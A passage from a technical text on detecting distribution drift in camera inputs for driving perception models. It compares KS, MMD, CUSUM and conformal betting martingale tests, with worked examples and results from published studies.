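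The main advantage of a classifier trained to distinguish recent inputs from the reference data is that it finds a useful comparison by itself and identifies the frames that look most typical of the new data. An engineer can look at these frames and see, for example, that they all show wet roads. But the classifier can just as easily use a watermark or a difference in compression, so an alarm may be caused by something irrelevant to the perception model.

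### Results on images

In 2018, Rabanser and colleagues compared combinations of these methods on two standard sets of small images, one of handwritten digits and one of photographs in ten classes. They altered the test images by adding noise, by rotating, moving and enlarging them, by removing images of one class, or by making changes designed to fool a classifier. They varied the strength of the changes and the share of images affected, which was 10%, 50% or 100%. They then tested whether each method detected the shift at the 5% significance level, using between 10 and 10,000 images, and repeated the experiments with five random splits of the data.

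Most methods first reduced each image to a short list of numbers. One list consisted of the ten class probabilities from an ordinary image classifier. Others came from standard compression methods or from autoencoders, including an untrained one with random parameters. The researchers then ran either a KS test on each number or one MMD test on the whole list. This table gives the share of shifts that some of the methods detected:

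| Method | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on class probabilities | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| MMD on untrained autoencoder features | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.61 | Not run |
| MMD on raw pixels | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.55 | Not run |
| Classifier trained to separate the samples | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.51 | 0.67 |

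The researchers had not expected separate KS tests to do as well as MMD, which tests all the numbers together. This result is useful to anyone who already has a classifier, because the classifier's outputs can serve as the scores. An object detector doesn't produce a single list of class probabilities for an image, so engineers would have to choose a comparable summary.

Detection rates varied widely around these averages, depending on the shift. The KS tests on class probabilities always detected a set of transformed zeros with 20 images, but they detected faint noise only 10% of the time, even with 10,000 images. With 100 images, they detected 64% of shifts that affected every image and 25% of those that affected one in ten. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that checks on single inputs may work better for shifts that affect only a small share of images.

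Their tests also detected a difference between the original training and test sets of digits, which had been assumed to follow the same distribution. The sixes in the training set lean slightly further to the right. This had no serious effect on the digit classifier, so the alarm was statistically correct but of little practical use. To separate harmful shifts from harmless ones, the researchers propose labelling the images that the separating classifier most confidently assigns to the new data and checking the original model on them. A fleet operator could do this afterwards, but it could not be done in a car while driving.

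More recent work supports parts of these findings. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), which concerns e-commerce data, reproduced the detection rates of the KS and MMD methods. Almansour and Tonguz found one test that reliably detected a shift from only 16 aerial images, although other tests needed more.

*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares all four kinds of test on synthetic data. Every test detected a difference in both shifted cases, and none did when the distributions were the same. In the milder shifted case, the trained classifier was right only 53.1% of the time, yet the KS test gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻³⁶. With large samples, a small difference can therefore produce a tiny p-value.

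Xu (2025), in *Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, designed an experiment with the BDD100K driving dataset. Each detector trains on 40,000 images, from none to half of which show night scenes. The program compresses the images and computes the MMD between each training set and a set of night images, to check whether a larger MMD goes with worse detection at night. The experiment compares whole datasets, which is easier than judging two seconds of video.

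### How false alarms add up

A false alarm rate of 5% is acceptable for one experiment but not for a monitor that repeats the test all day. At 30 frames a second, a camera delivers 108,000 frames an hour. Separate windows of 64 frames give about 1,690 tests an hour, and 5% of these is about 84 false alarms. The table shows how this changes with window size, for a KS test with 10,000 reference scores and independent frames:

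| Window | Time to fill | Tests per hour | False alarms per hour at the 5% level | Critical gap at the 5% level | Critical gap for one false alarm per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2.1 s | 1,690 | 84 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| 256 | 8.5 s | 422 | 21 | 0.086 | 0.12 |
| 1,024 | 34 s | 105 | 5 | 0.045 | 0.054 |

Longer windows reduce false alarms and detect smaller changes, but a car at 100 km/h covers almost a kilometre while a window of 1,024 frames fills.

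For a window of 64, limiting false alarms to one per 1,000 hours requires a gap of about 0.34, only twice the gap required at the 5% level. The dusk frames, with a gap of 0.71, would still trigger an alarm, but slight changes would not. A permutation test would also take more than 1.6 million shuffles to reach the small p-value needed for this false alarm rate.

Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. With 32 independent features each tested at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm per window is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted rate by the number of tests, so each feature is tested at 0.05/32, or 0.16%, and the critical gap for a window of 64 rises from 0.17 to 0.24. This keeps the total false alarm rate at or below 5% even if the features are related. The correction can then be stricter than necessary, because 32 features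 that always change together amount to only one test.

Engineers can apply the same correction to windows and features together. Allowing one false alarm an hour across 32 features and 1,690 windows requires a gap of 0.30. But they must fix the number of windows in advance, so the correction can't cover a drive of unlimited length. Tests that remain valid at every moment avoid this restriction. Engineers can also wait for two alarms in a row, which would reduce the 84 false alarms an hour to about four if successive windows were independent.

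In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured false alarms on census records with 14 features. He simulated 30 days of monitoring five times, with one batch of records a day. One detector he tested was the population stability index, which is common in industry. It sorts values into bins and compares the share in each bin with the share in the reference data. With a standard threshold and no real change, it raised an alarm on all 30 days for batches of 50 records, but on fewer than two days for batches of 200. With ten bins, a batch of 50 leaves only about five records in each, so the shares vary a lot by chance. A threshold that works for one window size can therefore cause constant false alarms at another.

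The study also shows that a joint test can miss a change in a single feature. When Singh changed only the age feature, the KS test detected the change on up to 90% of days, while MMD with default settings hardly ever did. The 13 unchanged features probably diluted the difference.

Singh reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but his detailed results show identical counts with and without it. For the KS test, both counts are at most 0.4 days in 30. A single uncorrected test at the 5% level should produce false alarms on about 1.5 days, so both sets of counts may have been computed with the corrected threshold. The study is therefore weak evidence of what the correction achieves.

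### Why consecutive frames break the tests

All these calculations assume independent frames, but video frames are correlated. If the correlation in brightness is 0.9 between successive frames and is multiplied by 0.9 with each further frame, the average of 64 frames is about as uncertain as the average of four independent ones. The average of 1,024 frames is about as uncertain as the average of 54 independent ones.

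With four independent frames, the critical gap at the 5% level would be about 0.6. A monitor that uses a threshold of 0.17 would raise an alarm for most ordinary windows, so the 84 false alarms an hour could rise to many hundreds. Permutation tests have the same weakness, because shuffling single frames removes the similarity between neighbouring frames and makes the real window look unusual.

Whether the inputs are independent also affects what an alarm means. A reference usually combines many streets, times and kinds of weather, whereas two seconds of video show one street. Almost every window therefore has a different distribution from the reference, even if it comes from the drives that produced the reference. An alarm is useful only if the window differs from the reference by more than windows from those drives normally do.

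Rabanser and colleagues list correlation between neighbouring time steps as an open problem for their methods. Engineers can reduce the effect of this correlation in several ways.

Subsampling keeps only some of the frames. If the correlation is 0.9 from one frame to the next, it is about 0.04 between frames a second apart. Keeping one frame a second makes the KS formula roughly correct for brightness that varies in this way, but a window of 64 then takes over a minute to fill, during which a car at 100 km/h travels 1.8 km. Subsampling also can't remove longer-lasting similarities, such as the trees that appear in frame after frame when the car spends ten minutes in a forest.

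Block methods keep consecutive frames together. A block permutation test shuffles whole stretches of video instead of single frames, which preserves the correlation within each stretch. To set a monitor's threshold, engineers can also cut held-out drives into windows of 64 consecutive frames, compute the KS gap for each, and choose a value that only the accepted share of windows exceeds. This method responds as fast as an ordinary test and makes no assumption about correlation within a window, but it needs a lot of data. A recording of 10,000 frames contains only 156 such windows. Setting the threshold for one false alarm an hour requires at least 1,690 windows, or about an hour of video, and preferably much more from many separate drives, because neighbouring windows also resemble each other.

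A matched reference contains only frames recorded in the same conditions as the recent inputs. A monitor on a motorway at night uses only reference frames from motorways at night, so the normal variety of roads doesn't count as a difference. Alternatively, engineers can reweight the reference frames to match the recent mix of scenes. If motorways make up 20% of the reference and 80% of recent driving, each motorway frame in the reference gets a weight of 4 and each of the other frames gets 0.25. With these weights, 10,000 independent frames give about the same precision as 3,100 equally weighted ones.

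Lu and colleagues use a related method to compare road tests of self-driving cars, so that a new software version doesn't look better just because it met easier traffic. They turn each scenario, such as another car cutting in, into one list of numbers, so a long scenario doesn't count as hundreds of frames. A classifier first checks whether two sets of scenarios differ. If the difference is moderate, they find the groups of similar scenarios that are more common in one set and reweight them, with an upper limit on each weight.

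Matching reduces false alarms only if the context information is correct, and it also hides some real changes. If a car that engineers tested mostly by day starts driving only at night, each night window may match the night reference. Detecting this change requires a separate check on how often each context occurs. Matching also doesn't account for correlation between inputs within a window, so it works best with thresholds computed from whole windows.

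### References that move with the data

A monitor can also compare the latest frames with those from a few minutes earlier. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* describes one such test, KSWIN, which compares the newest scores in a window with a random sample of the older ones. A sliding reference like this needs no stored training data and adapts to each new road. After a gradual change from day to night, the monitor stops raising alarms but can still detect a sudden fault.

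The same adaptation makes it insensitive to slow drift. Suppose a film of dirt on the lens darkens the image by half a level per minute and nothing else changes. A reference that covers the previous five minutes is on average 2.5 minutes old, so the latest frames are about 1.25 levels darker than the reference average. The KS gap is 0.025, far below the critical value of 0.17 for a window of 64. The gap is still 0.025 after an hour, when the image has darkened by 30 levels. With a fixed reference, the gap would reach 0.17 after about 17 minutes.

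A monitor with a fixed reference can raise an alarm for every window after a permanent but harmless change. *Drift-Aware Online Dynamic Learning for Nonstationary Multivariate Time Series* (2026), which predicts quality in an industrial process, replaces the reference only after drift has triggered an update of the model, so the reference always represents the data to which the model is currently adapted. Updating a perception model requires labelled images and a new round of testing, so the old reference would have to stay in place until engineers had approved the new model.

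Engineers can test against a fixed reference and a sliding one at the same time. An alarm from the sliding reference indicates a recent change, while an alarm from the fixed reference alone suggests a gradual departure from the training data. The two tests share one allowance for false alarms, so each needs a stricter threshold than it would alone.

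## Detecting drift in a continuous stream

A test on a window of 64 frames has to wait until the window is full, and a Bonferroni correction requires engineers to fix the number of windows in advance. Sequential tests avoid both restrictions by updating a running total of the evidence after every input, and they can raise an alarm at any moment.

### Cumulative sums

The classic sequential test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. Let xₜ be the score of frame t, measured in standard deviations from the reference average. The test starts at S₀ = 0 and computes

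Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k)

A CUSUM detector raises an alarm when its running sum Sₜ exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k makes the sum fall during normal driving. Because the sum can't drop below zero, a long normal stretch doesn't build up a negative total that would later hide a change.

In the running example, the reference brightness has an average of 120 and a standard deviation of 20. To detect darkening, let x be (120 − brightness)/20, with k = 0.5 and h = 4. The images darken from frame 6:

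| Frame | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 124 | 112 | 130 | 106 | 118 | 96 | 88 | 100 | 84 | 92 |
| x | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| S | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

The alarm comes at frame 10, the fifth dark frame. Even the darkest frame is only 1.8 standard deviations below average, and about one normal frame in 28 is at least that dark. To detect brightening as well, the monitor needs a second sum with the sign of x reversed.

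Engineers usually set k to half the shift they most want to detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is 0.5, and if brightness is normally distributed, x − 0.5 is the logarithm of how many times more likely the frame's brightness is after the shift than before it. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) describes CUSUM as starting a new likelihood test at every input and raising an alarm as soon as any of them crosses the threshold. It also cites proofs that no other test has a shorter worst-case delay at the same false alarm rate, provided the inputs are independent and the distributions before and after the change are known. For a road camera, the distribution after the change is unknown, and the reference data only approximate the distribution before it.

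### Two kinds of false alarm guarantee

Engineers usually set the CUSUM threshold h through the average run length, the average number of normal inputs before a false alarm. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, it is about 340 independent, normally distributed frames, or 34 seconds at ten frames a second. Raising h to 8.6 makes it about a hundred times longer, or about an hour, while the average delay in detecting a shift of one standard deviation grows by only one second, from about 8 frames to 18.

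A monitor is certain to raise a false alarm eventually, however long its average run length. If the average is an hour, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 15% in the first ten minutes and 63% in the first hour.

A stricter guarantee limits the probability that the monitor ever raises a false alarm, however long it runs, to a chosen α, such as 0.01. But the later a change occurs, the longer such a monitor takes to detect it, whereas CUSUM's worst-case delay doesn't depend on when the change occurs.

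The better choice depends on what an alarm triggers. If the car only slows down for a few seconds, a known rate of false alarms may be acceptable. If an alarm takes the car out of service or starts an expensive retraining, the stricter guarantee is preferable.

### Testing by betting

Most tests with the stricter guarantee use an imaginary gambler who bets that the data have changed. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1. Before each input arrives, the gambler chooses a bet bₜ, a rule that assigns a factor to every value the input could have. The wealth is then

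Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ · bₜ(xₜ)

The factors can't be negative, and their average must be at most 1 if nothing has changed. The gambler therefore can't expect to gain from normal data, so large wealth is evidence of a change. If the average factor is exactly 1, the wealth is a test martingale.

The monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. Ville's inequality, from 1939, guarantees that if nothing has changed,

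P( Mₜ ≥ 1/α for some t ) ≤ α

Suppose α is 0.01 and the gambler stops on reaching 100. No way of betting or stopping can raise the expected wealth above 1. If the gambler had more than a 1% chance of reaching 100, the expected wealth would be more than 1, so the chance can't exceed 1%.

The delay depends on how fast the wealth grows after a change. If it starts at 1 and grows by 10% per input, it passes the alarm threshold of 100 for α = 0.01 at the 49th input, or after about five seconds at ten frames a second. Reducing α to 0.001 adds only 24 inputs.

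### Bets on ranks

Each bet must be fair under a distribution that is not known exactly, so conformal test martingales bet on the rank of each score instead of its value. The rank u is the share of scores in a comparison pool that are lower than the new one, with ties broken at random. The pool contains the reference scores and the scores of all inputs since monitoring began. The rank works like a conformal p-value counted from the other end, so an unusually high score has a rank near 1. If the distribution has not changed, the ranks are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores.

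A simple bet on a rank is

b(u) = 1 + η (u − 0.5)

The gambler chooses η, between −2 and 2, before seeing the input. A positive η is a bet on high scores and a negative η on low ones. With η = 1, the ranks 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.95 multiply the wealth by 1.4, 1.2, 0.7 and 1.45, a combined factor of about 1.7. In practice, a program adjusts η after each input, based on which bets would have increased the wealth so far.

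*Retrain or not retrain* proposes running such a test alongside any trained model to find out when the model needs retraining. The software library MAPIE includes two versions, described in its *Online martingale exchangeability tests for a deployed classifier*. One bets on an excess of small p-values and mainly detects changes in one direction. The other estimates the whole distribution of p-values, so it can detect more kinds of change, but it needs a warm-up period.

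### How changed data enter the comparison pool

After a change, the new inputs also join the pool, so later inputs are partly compared with data like themselves. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) makes this visible by splitting the rank into two parts. For the ℓth input after a change,

u = (T·F + V) / (T + ℓ)

where T is the number of scores in the pool from before the change, F is the share of them below the new score, and V counts the lower scores from after the change. Suppose the pool holds 1,000 normal scores and the changed frames are on average brighter than 95% of them. Compared with each other, the changed frames have an average rank of only 0.5. At ten frames a second, the average rank develops like this:

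| Time since the change | Changed frames in the pool | Average rank of the next frame | Average factor with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 | 0.95 | 1.45 |
| 10 s | 100 | 0.91 | 1.41 |
| 100 s | 1,000 | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| 15 min | 9,000 | 0.55 | 1.05 |

A change this strong would trigger an alarm within seconds. A weak change takes many more inputs to detect, and by then the pool may contain enough scores from the changed inputs to hide it. With only 100 normal scores in the pool, the average rank would drop to 0.73 after ten seconds, so changes soon after monitoring starts are the hardest to detect.

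Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this effect "test-time contamination" in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. In their demonstration, the ranks jump after a change at the 300th input and then gradually return towards 0.5.

In an experiment in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021), a change in class proportions reduced a classifier's accuracy by more than 10%. Only a small fraction of 50 conformal test martingales detected the change, even when some normal data came first. According to the paper, these tests also generally can't distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones.

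### A fixed reference with a penalty

Comparing every input with the reference data alone prevents contamination, but it breaks the false alarm guarantee because every rank depends on the same sample. Suppose 1,000 reference scores happen to be slightly low, an ordinary sampling error, so normal inputs have an average rank of 0.51. A gambler who learns to bet on this error gains about 0.06% per input and reaches a wealth of 100 after roughly 7,700 inputs, or 13 minutes. Every monitor with such a reference would eventually raise a false alarm.

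Shaer and colleagues keep the fixed reference and charge the gambler for its possible error. Apart from a scaling constant, their bet is

b(u) = 1 + η (u − 0.5) − |η| ε

where ε is the sampling error of the reference scores from the DKW inequality. With 1,000 scores and 90% confidence, ε is 0.039. The wealth can grow systematically only if the average rank differs from 0.5 by more than that. For normally distributed brightness with a standard deviation of 20, this corresponds to a shift of about 3 levels. With 100 reference scores, ε is 0.12 and the shift must be about 9 levels. Smaller shifts may never trigger an alarm, no matter how long they last.

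The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α if the reference is within the stated error, and there is a chance δ that the reference is outside it. With the experiment's settings of α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the overall chance of a false alarm is at most 14.5%, although the measured rates were below 5%.

In simulations with 1,000 reference scores, the fixed-reference method detected sudden, delayed and gradual changes faster than a standard conformal test martingale. Shaer and colleagues also tested both methods on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption such as noise, blur and snow. The score was the entropy of a classifier's output probabilities, a measure of its uncertainty. The fixed-reference method was faster with 500 or more reference images, but with 100 the penalty outweighed the benefit of avoiding contamination.

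The method can also miss a change completely. If half the frames become brighter and the other half darker, the average rank stays at 0.5 and betting in either direction gains nothing.

### Replacing the penalty with exact odds

Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the penalty by calculating how repeated use of one reference affects the ranks. Sorted from low to high, n reference scores leave n + 1 gaps, counting the two ends. If nothing has changed, the chance that input t falls into gap j is

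(1 + Nⱼ) / (n + t)

where Nⱼ is the number of earlier inputs that fell into that gap. With 999 reference scores, the first input has a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing in any particular gap. The second has a 2 in 1,001 chance of landing in the same gap as the first, since a gap that has already caught an input is probably wider than average. A gambler who bets against these exact odds plays a fair game, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most α without any extra allowance for a bad reference.

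Kuang and Xia run two bets side by side and average their wealth. One bet gains wealth when scores move up or down, and the other when they move towards or away from the middle. The combination therefore also detects the symmetric change described above, which Shaer and colleagues' method had almost no chance of detecting within the experiment. The up-or-down bet alone reached an 80% detection rate sooner than the older method in all the synthetic settings from Shaer and colleagues' study.

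Even with exact odds, a small reference leaves uncertainty, because a long run of high ranks could mean either that the inputs have changed or that the reference happened to contain too few high scores. If the change is present from the start, the average signal per input falls to about half after n inputs and to a tenth after 9n, the same rate at which the average rank falls back in a growing pool. Kuang and Xia prove that a reference of fixed size limits the detection power of every test that makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The practical remedy is to collect more reference data.

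### Changes after a long normal period

A monitor may run for hours before anything changes, and during that time the gambler tends to lose money even on fair bets. For example, a bet that multiplies the wealth by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability has an average factor of 1, but one win and one loss leave 75% of the starting wealth. Shaer and colleagues' penalty adds to the losses. After a change, the gambler first has to win back these losses.

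If a constant bet loses 1% per normal input, 4,000 inputs shrink a wealth of 1 to about 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. Returning to 1 then takes 422 inputs that each gain 10%. CUSUM avoids this problem by resetting to zero, but resetting a gambler's wealth in the same way would replace lost money with new money, so Ville's inequality would no longer apply.

Shaer and colleagues limit the losses by placing no bet while the program's suggested η is close to zero. Liu and colleagues found that this doesn't solve the problem. For a shift of one standard deviation, the older method's median delay was 24 inputs when the change came at the start and 216 when it came after 4,000 normal inputs.

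Their own method keeps the fixed reference and the penalty but divides the initial wealth among many portfolios, one starting at each input. Each portfolio holds only cash until it starts, so it loses nothing before then. It then divides its money among cash, a bet on higher scores and a bet on lower scores. It combines all possible fixed splits, giving the most weight to those that have earned the most. One portfolio always starts right after the change, with its money intact and no influence from earlier data.

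Because all the portfolios share the initial wealth of 1, Ville's inequality still applies. The shares must add up to 1 over an unlimited number of starting times, so later portfolios get less. The first receives 37% of that wealth. For a portfolio that starts after t₀ inputs, the smaller share lowers the log-wealth (the natural logarithm of the wealth) by about ln t₀.

In the earlier example, the alarm took 49 inputs at 10% growth. After 4,000 normal inputs, not knowing when the change would start raises the log-wealth needed for an alarm by about ln 4,000, or 8.3. Each input contributes ln 1.1, or 0.095, so the alarm takes about 87 more inputs, for a total of 136. The formula also has a smaller term that grows even more slowly. The portfolio starting at input 4,001 receives about 1/400,000 of the wealth, and making up for that alone would take about 135 inputs instead of 87. Neighbouring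 portfolios also gain wealth after the change, which shortens the delay.

Liu and colleagues prove that any test that limits the total chance of a false alarm over the whole stream must have a detection delay of at least order ln t₀, where t₀ is the time the drift starts, even if engineers know the distributions before and after the drift exactly. Intuitively, a total false alarm chance of 1% has to be divided among all possible starting times, so later ones get a smaller share.

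In their experiments, the new method detected late changes two to five times faster than the older one:

| Test | Normal inputs before the change | Older method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of one standard deviation, inputs needed to detect 90% of changes | 4,000 | 245 | 72 |
| ImageNet-C with 1,000 reference images, median delay | 8,000 | 245 | 51 |

When the change came at the start of the synthetic data, all the methods took about equally long to detect it. The new method has no settings to tune apart from α and δ, which matters because the best settings for the older method depend on how long the normal period will last. However, the new method's computing time grows slightly faster than the square of the number of inputs. An hour of video at ten frames a second has 36,000 frames, so a vehicle would probably have to restart the test regularly or check fewer frames. Each restart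 also adds a new chance α of a false alarm.

### A detector for camera images

The guarantees assume independent or exchangeable inputs, so they may not hold for correlated video frames. *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2022) nevertheless combines conformal p-values, betting and CUSUM in a detector for cameras, and tunes the detector's thresholds by experiment.

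One drift detector was tested on a simulated emergency braking system. A perception network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images, and a controller applied the brakes. The network was trained on 8,160 images with rain between 0 and 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. Another 2,040 images served as the reference. In one drive with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 9 metres and the car hit the stopped car.

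The detector used one of two scores. The first was the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder, which can produce several slightly different copies of each frame and so gives several p-values per frame. The second came from a network trained to map normal images close to a single point. The score was the squared distance from that point, and the detector used the p-values of the last 10 to 20 frames. In both cases, it combined the p-values, where small means unfamiliar, into

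M = ∫₀¹ ∏ᵢ ε pᵢ^(ε−1) dε

The integral averages over all values of ε, each a different bet on small p-values, so engineers don't have to choose one. A single p-value of 0.01 gives M = 4.5. Ten such values give about 180 million, while ten values of 0.5 give about 0.2. With the autoencoder, a CUSUM then summed the logarithm of M across frames.

Cai and Koutsoukos simulated 200 drives at 20 frames a second. In 92 of them, the rain gradually rose above 20:

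| Score | False alarms in 108 normal drives | Missed changes in 92 drives | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.9 to 1.0 s |
| Distance from the centre | 0 to 2 | 0 | 0.6 to 0.9 s |

The ranges cover six settings for each score. The rain increased by at most half a unit per frame, so the alarm typically came within ten units of the limit. At the starting speed of about 95 km/h, a car covers 16 to 26 metres during these delays.

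They chose the settings by searching for combinations with few false alarms and short delays, apparently on the same 200 drives, so the results are probably somewhat optimistic. A user would also need examples of the expected change to tune the detector this well.

Ville's inequality doesn't apply to this detector. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, treated the p-values from several copies of one frame as independent, but the 2022 paper acknowledges that they are not. If a frame contains an unusual traffic sign, all its copies will probably have a large error. The second score uses windows longer than the time over which the scores stay correlated, about nine frames, but neighbouring frames inside a window are still correlated.

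The effect is visible in a false alarm on one normal drive, with a window of 20 frames and a threshold of 16 on the logarithm of M. If this is the natural logarithm, M had reached about 9 million. If the bets had been fair, the chance of M getting that high in at least one of the roughly 15,000 windows would have been at most about 0.2%.

Cai and Koutsoukos also leave the added 1 out of the p-value formula, and a single p-value of 0 makes M infinite.

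They then tested the detector on real recordings from Ford, after training it on a drive on freeways and bridges in cloudy weather. On 50 normal sequences and 50 from a sunny residential area, it raised no false alarms and missed at most one change, with an average delay of 1.4 to 1.9 seconds. This was an easy test because both the weather and the type of road had changed. A monitor for a car that may drive in both places must not raise an alarm at such a change.

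In another simulation, lines painted on the road misled a network that steered the car. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 drives, but only 69 ended in a crash. To make alarms more relevant, Cai and Koutsoukos weighted each pixel by its influence on the perception network's output. The weighting reduced the effect of a traffic sign that the autoencoder copied badly. It also lengthened the delay with the autoencoder to 1.1 to 1.2 seconds, partly because light rain above the limit hardly affected the distance estimate at first.

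The autoencoder version of the detector was too slow for real time, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe the detector as fast enough. The autoencoder took about 65 milliseconds to process 20 copies of a frame, while a new frame arrived every 50 milliseconds. With the other score, the detector needed less than 3 milliseconds.

### Adapting to mild shifts

An input test raises an alarm for any lasting change it can detect, including changes the model handles well. In *WATCH*, Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to reserve alarms for shifts that make the model's errors unpredictable. Their main test bets on the ranks of the model's errors, measured, for example, as the difference between the predicted and true values. A second test uses only the inputs and measures how far each one is from its nearest neighbours.

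When the second test detects a change in the inputs, the main test starts reweighting the old inputs to match the distribution of the new ones, as a monitor can do with reference frames. The weights come from a classifier trained to separate old inputs from new ones. The main test then ranks each new error among the weighted old errors.

If a car starts driving mostly on motorways, for example, its new errors should resemble its old errors on motorways, so the ranks stay evenly spread and the gambler gains nothing. If the new inputs are unlike any of the old ones, no weighting can make the old errors match the new ones, and the gambler's wealth grows until it triggers the alarm.

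The two tests together also indicate the cause of an alarm. An alarm from the main test together with a detected input change suggests that the inputs have moved too far from the old ones. If the main test raises an alarm but the inputs look unchanged, the cause is probably a concept shift.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on small photographs by making some of them brighter. These results are averages of five runs:

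| Brightness change | Share of unaltered images | Standard conformal test | WATCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | No alarm | No alarm |
| Level 1 | Over 50% | Alarm | No alarm |
| Level 3 | 40% | Alarm | Some reaction, no alarm |
| Level 5 | 30% | Alarm | Alarm |

They also measured how quickly WATCH detects concept shifts on three tables of non-image data, and compared it with a test that tracks how often the true value falls outside the model's predicted range. This table gives the average delay in inputs, using the weighted version of each method:

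| Data | WATCH, chance of any false alarm at most 1% | WATCH, average run length of 20,000 | Tracking prediction failures, chance of any false alarm at most 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical expenses | 116 | 102 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 156 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 143 | 803 |

Under the same strict limit on false alarms, WATCH detected drift three to five times faster than a method that tracks prediction failures. Controlling only the average run length, the expected time before a false alarm, shortened its delay by another 12% to 18%. For that version, Prinster and colleagues used the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which is related to CUSUM but adds up the evidence for all possible starting times of the drift instead of using only the strongest.

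The main test needs the correct answer for every input, which a moving car doesn't have. Only the input test could run on board, and on its own it would again raise alarms for harmless shifts. A fleet operator could run the full method on recordings after people had labelled them, but with a delay of days or weeks instead of seconds.

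## Bounding the size of a deviation and its effect on accuracy

WATCH can ignore harmless shifts only if it receives the correct label for every input. Without labels, a monitor can still measure how far the incoming data have moved and raise an alarm only when the distance exceeds a stated tolerance. A bound on this distance is easy to compute for a single score, but working out what it implies about the perception model's errors is much harder.

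### Significance and size

Camera data from two days almost never have exactly the same distribution. With 100,000 independent frames in each sample, the critical KS gap at the 5% level is 0.006, and a shift of a third of one brightness level is enough to produce it.

A p-value depends on both the size of a shift and the amount of data. In one experiment, *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* added noise to different fractions of the images in a sample. The median p-value of the KS tests fell below 0.05 at 50 images when every image had noise, but only at 10,000 when one in ten did. An engineer who sees only a p-value just below 0.05 can't tell these two cases apart.

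*Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems* (2022) favours measures of effect size, which describe how large a difference is. Cohen's d, for example, is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. It is 1.5 for the dusk frames and 0.05 for a shift of one brightness level, however many frames the monitor collects. In a small window, though, d can be large by chance. The average of 16 ordinary frames is typically off by a quarter of a standard deviation, so the monitor also needs a margin of error.

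A tolerance test combines the two. If P is the reference distribution, Q the incoming one and ε the tolerance, it compares these hypotheses:

H₀: d(P, Q) ≤ ε

H₁: d(P, Q) > ε

With ε = 0, this is an ordinary drift test.

### An interval for the KS distance

The KS distance between P and Q is the largest gap between their true distribution functions F and G. The monitor only has the sample curves Fₙ and Gₘ, each of which contains an error. At any score x, the triangle inequality gives

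|F(x) − G(x)| ≤ |F(x) − Fₙ(x)| + |Fₙ(x) − Gₘ(x)| + |Gₘ(x) − G(x)|

The true distance can therefore exceed the observed one by at most the sum of the two sampling errors. The same argument with the roles reversed shows that it can't be smaller by more than that sum either. *One and two sample Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz-Massart type inequalities for differing underlying distributions* (Underwood and Paillusson, 2024) starts from this result, and the DKW inequality limits each error.

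Suppose there are 10,000 reference values, 1,000 recent values and an observed gap of 0.10. At 95% confidence for each sample, the error is at most 0.014 for the reference values and √(3.69/2,000), or 0.043, for the recent values. Together the errors are at most 0.057, so the true gap is between about 0.04 and 0.16. This range holds with at least 90% confidence, because each of the two error limits fails with a probability of at most 5%.

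| Tolerance | Interval from 0.04 to 0.16 | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | Entirely above the tolerance | The deviation is too large |
| 0.10 | On both sides of it | Undecided |
| 0.20 | Entirely below it | The deviation is within the tolerance |

Engineers have to decide in advance what the monitor does when the interval contains the tolerance. If it raises an alarm only when the whole interval is above the tolerance, it rarely rejects acceptable data but may miss an excessive shift. Raising an alarm unless the whole interval is below the tolerance produces more alarms, but the absence of an alarm is then evidence that the deviation is small. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (2021) uses two thresholds, with a zone between "close" and "far" where either answer is acceptable.

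The sum of the two errors is a conservative bound, because the two samples seldom both have the maximum error. Underwood and Paillusson derive tighter formulas for two independent samples. For the sample sizes above, their best formula gives a total error of about 0.047, which narrows the interval to 0.05–0.15.

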